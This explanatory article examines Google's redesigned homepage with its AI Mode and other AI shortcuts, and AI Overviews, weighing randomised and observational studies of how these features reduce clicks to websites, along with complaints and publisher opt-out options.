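The new layout probably moves only a small share of searches into AI Mode, because people who press Enter still get ordinary results. AI Overviews take many more visits away from websites, and they appear on ordinary results pages whether or not the homepage has a Search button. Nobody outside Google has measured the effect of the homepage change, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other parts of search.

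### Who might click an AI button?

People who have always clicked the Search button and don't know that Enter works may open AI Mode by accident, as Brinkmann warned in August. Even if Stein is right that most people press Enter, 1 percent of Google's homepage visitors would still be very many people.

Many regular users may not notice the shortcuts. Schwartz expected to ignore them after two decades of ignoring I'm Feeling Lucky. But people who clicked Google Search every day are used to looking where the shortcuts now are, so they are more likely to click one.

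Someone who clicks an AI shortcut by mistake can still visit a website. AI Mode's answers contain links, and since late November the AI Mode button has also led back to ordinary search, but the person has to notice one or the other.

### What happens when a default changes

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested how much defaults matter with 2,354 desktop users, 96 percent of whom searched mostly on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months after the first survey.

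The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in that group chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81 percent accepted. After that, these people could go back to Google, but nobody reminded them to. Two weeks later, 60 percent of them were still using Bing, and after two months 46 percent were.

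In the exit survey, 38 percent of those who stayed with Bing said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. The researchers also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks and then made them choose again. A third of those who had accepted $10 kept Bing, so the trial had changed some people's minds.

Google's homepage change is much weaker than changing the default search engine. People in the experiment got Bing every time they searched, without doing anything. On the new homepage, people who type a query and press Enter still get ordinary results, so the 46 percent figure is not an estimate of how many people will take up AI Mode.

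The finding about experience is more relevant. Someone who clicks Brainstorm out of curiosity may like it and come back, as some Google users came to like Bing. But those users had used Bing for two weeks, which is a much longer trial than a single click.

The result about forgetting could also matter now that the AI Mode button works as a switch. If the search box remembers its last setting, someone could turn AI Mode on once and then unintentionally send searches to it for weeks by pressing Enter. Nobody has reported whether the box remembers the setting.

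The experiment may also have missed the people Brinkmann had in mind. Allcott and colleagues recruited people who take online surveys, and their sample was richer and better educated than American adults in general, so few of them would have needed to be told that pressing Enter runs a search.

### Prominent buttons and forced redirects

What people click also depends on where items appear on a page. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes experiments on how Google and Bing display their results, which found that position mattered more for searches with many candidate results. A person choosing among twenty similar links has little reason to prefer one, so position can determine which one they click.

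That applies only partly to the homepage. Someone looking up a train time has a clear purpose, and a shortcut for making images is unlikely to change it. The AI Mode button should attract more of these users, because they can use it to answer the question they have already typed.

A trial with AI Mode itself suggests that many people resist it when they have no choice. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly assigned 1,065 American desktop users of Chrome to three groups for two weeks. The first group used Google as usual. A browser extension hid AI Overviews for the second group and opened AI Mode for every search in the third, which had 295 people.

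The AI Mode group lost far more people than the other two. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that uses the "udm=14" code to get around it. Those who remained rated their satisfaction with Google at about 2.9 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the ordinary search group.

The trial sent every search to AI Mode, which is a much more drastic change than adding three shortcuts. That included searches poorly suited to AI Mode, such as looking for a bank's login page, so people who disliked it in the trial might still choose it for a complicated question. Still, the dropout suggests that shortcuts alone won't turn reluctant users into regular ones, because many people noticed what they had lost and went to some trouble to get it back.

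### Complaints about having no choice

Google released its November homepage "despite complaints from users and employees alike", according to *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent* (Dent, 2026) in Engadget. The employees' complaint was probably about schools, not the homepage. A day earlier, Engadget had published *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools* (Washenko, 2026), about the Alphabet Workers Union's objection to Google bundling its AI tools with Search.

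More than 550 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools have Search without AI, NPR reported in *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026). Parents and educators had protested outside Google offices in six cities to ask for the same thing. Google said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". TechRadar interpreted this as a warning for everyone else in *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*.

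In November, Google announced that turning off its AI tools would also end access to Search. On 2 December, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’* that parents had brought a class action accusing Google of forcing students to use AI.

It is less clear which users' complaints Dent meant. They may include the October complaints about the sidebar, or the objection TechRadar's writer raised in May, that the search box has no opt-out. That writer also imagined a future in which AI Overviews are the only results. Among readers who commented on Brinkmann's August article, one objected more to having AI imposed than to AI itself, while another called Gemini one of the biggest time-savers in decades.

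These complaints don't show how many people are unhappy, and the employees' campaign would exist even if Google had kept the Search button. But like the critics of the homepage, the people complaining object that Google makes AI part of Search whether or not people want it. That objection applies more strongly to AI Overviews than to the shortcuts, because anyone can ignore a shortcut, while an overview comes with the results page unless the user chooses the Web filter or something similar.

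### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published the best-known study of clicks in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, by Pew's Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), describes how 900 American adults let the researchers record their browsing in March 2025. In April, the researchers collected the results pages for the participants' searches and found that about 18 percent had an AI Overview.

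People clicked a search result on 8 percent of their visits to pages with an overview, and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They also ended their browsing more often on pages with an overview, on 26 percent of visits compared with 16 percent on pages without one. This last measure is rather loose, because the researchers counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds.

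These figures don't prove that the overviews caused the difference. Google tends to show overviews for questions, and people asking a simple question may need only one fact, which they could have read in the extract under a link without clicking. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of each query, but wording is only a rough guide to what someone wants. Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

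Agarwal and Sen's trial avoids the main problem because it randomly assigned people to see overviews or not. When the extension hid an overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95 percent of people in each group either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure whether it had changed.

About 42 percent of searches triggered an overview, whether it was shown or hidden. On these searches, people clicked through to websites 0.61 times per search with the overview hidden and 0.38 times with it showing, a fall of 38 percent. The share of these searches with no click to a website rose from 54 to 72 percent. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the overview caused the difference.

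Agarwal and Sen found more clicks per search than Pew did, partly because they counted every click during a search, whereas Pew recorded only what a person did next after each visit to a results page. Comparisons within each study are therefore more useful than comparisons between their totals.

The paper's June revision put the fall at 39.8 percent, PPC Land reported. The same article lists studies by the marketing companies Ahrefs and Seer Interactive, which did not assign people at random.

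| Study | Data or publication date | What the figure covers | Fall in clicks | Random groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Visits that led to a click on a result | 47% | No |
| Ahrefs | Published April 2025 | Clicks to top-ranking websites | 34.5% | No |
| Seer Interactive | June 2024 to September 2025 | Click rates for 42 client organisations | 61% | No |
| Ahrefs | Published February 2026 | Clicks to top-ranking pages | 58% | No |
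| Agarwal and Sen, revised | January and February 2026 | Clicks to websites per search | 39.8% | Yes |

The randomised figure is the best estimate of an overview's effect on a search, at least for American desktop users. The larger figures may include the effects of other changes, such as people asking a chatbot instead, or may reflect pages that lose more than the average. A high-ranking page has more clicks to lose. In the trial, clicks on the first ordinary result roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.23 per search, when the extension hid an overview at the top of the page.

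Overviews lower down the page made no difference to clicks. This may be because people look at the top first, but Google decides where each overview goes, so searches with lower overviews may also have differed in other ways.

The overviews had no measurable benefit for the people who saw them. People with and without overviews gave almost identical scores for satisfaction, the quality of information and how easy it was to find. This makes it harder to argue that websites are losing visits because overviews make searchers much better off. Overviews may still be useful, since a five-point scale could miss a few seconds saved on each search.

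The effect also varies between websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used the American launch of AI Overviews to study Wikipedia. According to Agarwal and Sen, it compared traffic to articles in English with traffic to the same articles in other languages, which the launch presumably didn't affect. The paper contrasts its findings with other research that found increased engagement on Reddit, a discussion site. An overview can easily repeat a fact from an encyclopedia, but someone choosing a pushchair may still want to read what other parents think.

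### What AI Mode does to clicks

AI Mode probably sends fewer people to websites than ordinary search does. In Agarwal and Sen's trial, people in the AI Mode group clicked through 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual, including on searches without an overview. In AI Mode, 70 percent of searches led to no website, compared with 60 percent in ordinary search.

The real difference could be larger because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. Someone who asked about flights, then hotels, then restaurants would have made three searches on the ordinary page but one in AI Mode. Clicks from all three questions would count toward that one search, which overstates how often AI Mode sends people to websites.

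The dropout could have biased the result in the other direction. People who like to read several websites had more reason to leave the AI Mode group, so those who remained may have been people who click less anyway. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat this part of the trial as exploratory. It also measured the effect of AI Mode handling every search, whereas someone who chooses AI Mode from the homepage is more likely to have a question that suits it.

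A second study, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), examined AI Mode's effect on websites by comparing Reddit's ordinary content with its adult content, which Google's AI features don't cite. It also separated topics where a summary can state the fact a person wants from topics where people need to hear about others' experience. The experience-based topics had an advantage under AI Overviews, but it shrank after AI Mode's wider release on 21 August 2025.

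One possible explanation is that people who read an overview become curious about others' experience and go to Reddit, whereas people in AI Mode can ask a follow-up question. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because other things could have changed at the same time. The August date is also late for American users, who could already use AI Mode in May.

AI answers don't always take readers away from a publisher. In late 2024, The Washington Post randomly showed 10,922 readers an AI answer above the results of its own site search, while 26,639 others saw the usual results. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely. But the answers cited only the newspaper's own articles, so readers were still on its site whether or not they clicked a citation. If Google answers a question from the same articles, readers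 have to click through to reach the newspaper's site.

### Google's reply about total clicks

Google's main reply is that its unpaid results still send websites about as many clicks in total as before. Liz Reid, its head of Search, wrote in August 2025 that this number had been fairly stable over the previous year. She has also described clicks from pages with AI Overviews as "higher-quality clicks", and Nick Fox, another Google executive, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving", according to PPC Land.

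Total clicks can stay stable even if clicks per search fall sharply, as long as the number of searches grows enough. In Agarwal and Sen's trial, people averaged 0.64 clicks per search without overviews and 0.52 with them. At those rates, Google would need about 23 percent more searches to keep total clicks the same (0.64 / 0.52 ≈ 1.23).

Google says that searches are growing quickly, though it hasn't published the rate. That growth would count in favour of overviews if they caused it. The trial found no clear effect on how often people searched, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase.

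The trial also counted each person's clicks over the two weeks, which is a more direct test. People who saw overviews made about 51 clicks to websites, compared with about 60 for people who didn't, so overviews cut clicks by roughly 15 percent in this sample. If Google's total clicks to websites stayed the same despite this, something else must have been adding clicks, and websites would have had more without the overviews.

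Other evidence often quoted against Google doesn't settle the question. As much as 68 percent of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But because this is a share of searches, the total number of clicks to websites could still be stable if people searched more.

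The same article reports that Business Insider's visits from unpaid search results fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 percent of its staff. That period began about two years before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, so the overviews can't explain all of the fall. Some websites could also lose visits to others while the total stays stable.

The trial gave less support to the claim about quality. According to PPC Land's account of the June revision, the researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a site within ten seconds, or how long they stayed. The visits that overviews prevented therefore seem to have been about as engaged as those that remained. The trial didn't measure purchases, so it can't test Google's suggestion that the remaining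 visitors are more likely to buy something.

Google could settle the argument about totals by publishing them. Website owners are getting more data. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 2 December that Google was documenting new click figures in its Search Console reports. But each owner sees only their own site's figures, which can't show how many clicks the site would have had without AI answers.

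### Would the person have visited a website?

A website loses a visit to an AI answer only if the person would otherwise have gone there. The three shortcuts differ a lot in how often that is the case.

| Control | Example | Would a website otherwise have had a visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Create images | A picture for a party invitation | Usually not, apart from sites offering stock photos or clip art |
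| Ask about files | Finding a date in a contract | Usually not, unless the person also wants general advice |
| Brainstorm | Ideas for a weekend in Lisbon | Often, since travel sites publish such lists |
| AI Mode button | Almost any question | Often, since it competes directly with the results page |

"Create images" accounts for little of the risk to website traffic, and "Ask about files" works mainly on material that isn't on the web. "Brainstorm" could take more visits from websites. Travel sites, recipe sites and gift guides all supply ideas, and many depend on visitors who arrive without a particular page in mind.

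The trial's results by type of search fit this pattern. According to PPC Land, 71 percent of searches were for information, and hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks to each affected search. The researchers found no clear effect when people were trying to reach a particular site or complete a purchase, but they had fewer of those searches, so a small effect could still exist.

Reid made a similar distinction in a November interview. In *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*, Schwartz (2026) quotes her as saying that people "want AI and the web" and reports her examples of websites that AI can easily replace and others that it can't. Google therefore accepts that some sites will lose out, while describing the web as thriving.

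*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Not all of this gap represents lost visits. The study compares whole sessions with single queries, and people also use ChatGPT for tasks, such as rewriting an email, that would never have led them to a website. As the shortcuts bring more of these tasks to Google, its clicks per query could fall without any website losing a visitor.

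### How much could the homepage add?

Tom's Guide argued that a homepage that steers people toward AI could make websites lose visits faster. Critics in NPR's May report on the redesigned search box feared "Google Zero", in which AI queries kill off web search and the businesses that depend on its clicks. Agarwal and Sen's figures roughly indicate how much the new buttons could add to the loss of visits.

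In the trial, 100 ordinary searches led to about 52 clicks to websites, compared with about 36 for 100 searches in AI Mode. If the layout moved 2 of every 100 homepage searches into AI Mode, a hypothetical figure, websites would lose about a third of a click, or 0.6 percent of the 52. Even if AI Mode sent nobody to a website, they would lose only about one click, or 2 percent. By comparison, AI Overviews already reduce clicks by about 12 per 100 searches.

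The share of all Google searches would be smaller still, because many people search from the browser's address bar and never see the homepage. But the new layout could change habits over several years. If 20 searches in 100 moved to AI Mode, websites would lose about three clicks, or 6 percent. Tom's Guide could be right in the long run, but the missing button would be only one of many reasons.

The search box may matter more than the buttons under it. Since May it has encouraged people to write longer questions, and Chapekis and colleagues found that longer queries and those beginning with a question word were more likely to produce an AI Overview. If the share of searches with an overview rose from 42 to 52 percent, and each extra overview had the same effect as in the trial, websites would lose about two more clicks per 100 searches. That is several times the loss from moving two searches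 to AI Mode, and it would occur even among people who always press Enter.

### Can publishers keep their pages out of AI answers?

UK rules now give publishers a way to keep their content out of Google's AI answers. Stronach's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* reports that Mrinalini Loew, a general manager at Google, said the company would test the controls in the UK before releasing them worldwide. Search Console already has a setting for including a site in generative AI features.

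The EU doesn't appear to have a comparable rule yet. On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google breaks competition law by using publishers' content for AI without fair payment or a workable opt-out, PPC Land reported. The investigation could eventually lead to new obligations, but it doesn't itself give publishers any control.

A publisher anywhere should also be able to keep a page out of AI answers by stopping Google from showing a snippet of it. But the page then appears in ordinary results without a description, which gives people less reason to click.

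Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, called the UK rules only a first step. As Stronach reports, he complained that they give publishers no way to earn money from AI use and leave it unclear how anyone would enforce them against Google. Publishers also can't easily predict which of their pages an AI Overview will affect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing one.

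Opting out may not bring many visitors back, either. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews supplied only about 8 percent of clicks, so a publisher gives up little by leaving. But Google can still write the overview from other sites' pages, which leaves searchers with an answer at the top of the page and no more reason to click than before. Opting out would do more if most good sources on a subject did it together, because the answers would get worse or disappear. No publisher can arrange that alone, and each has a reason to stay in if its competitors leave.
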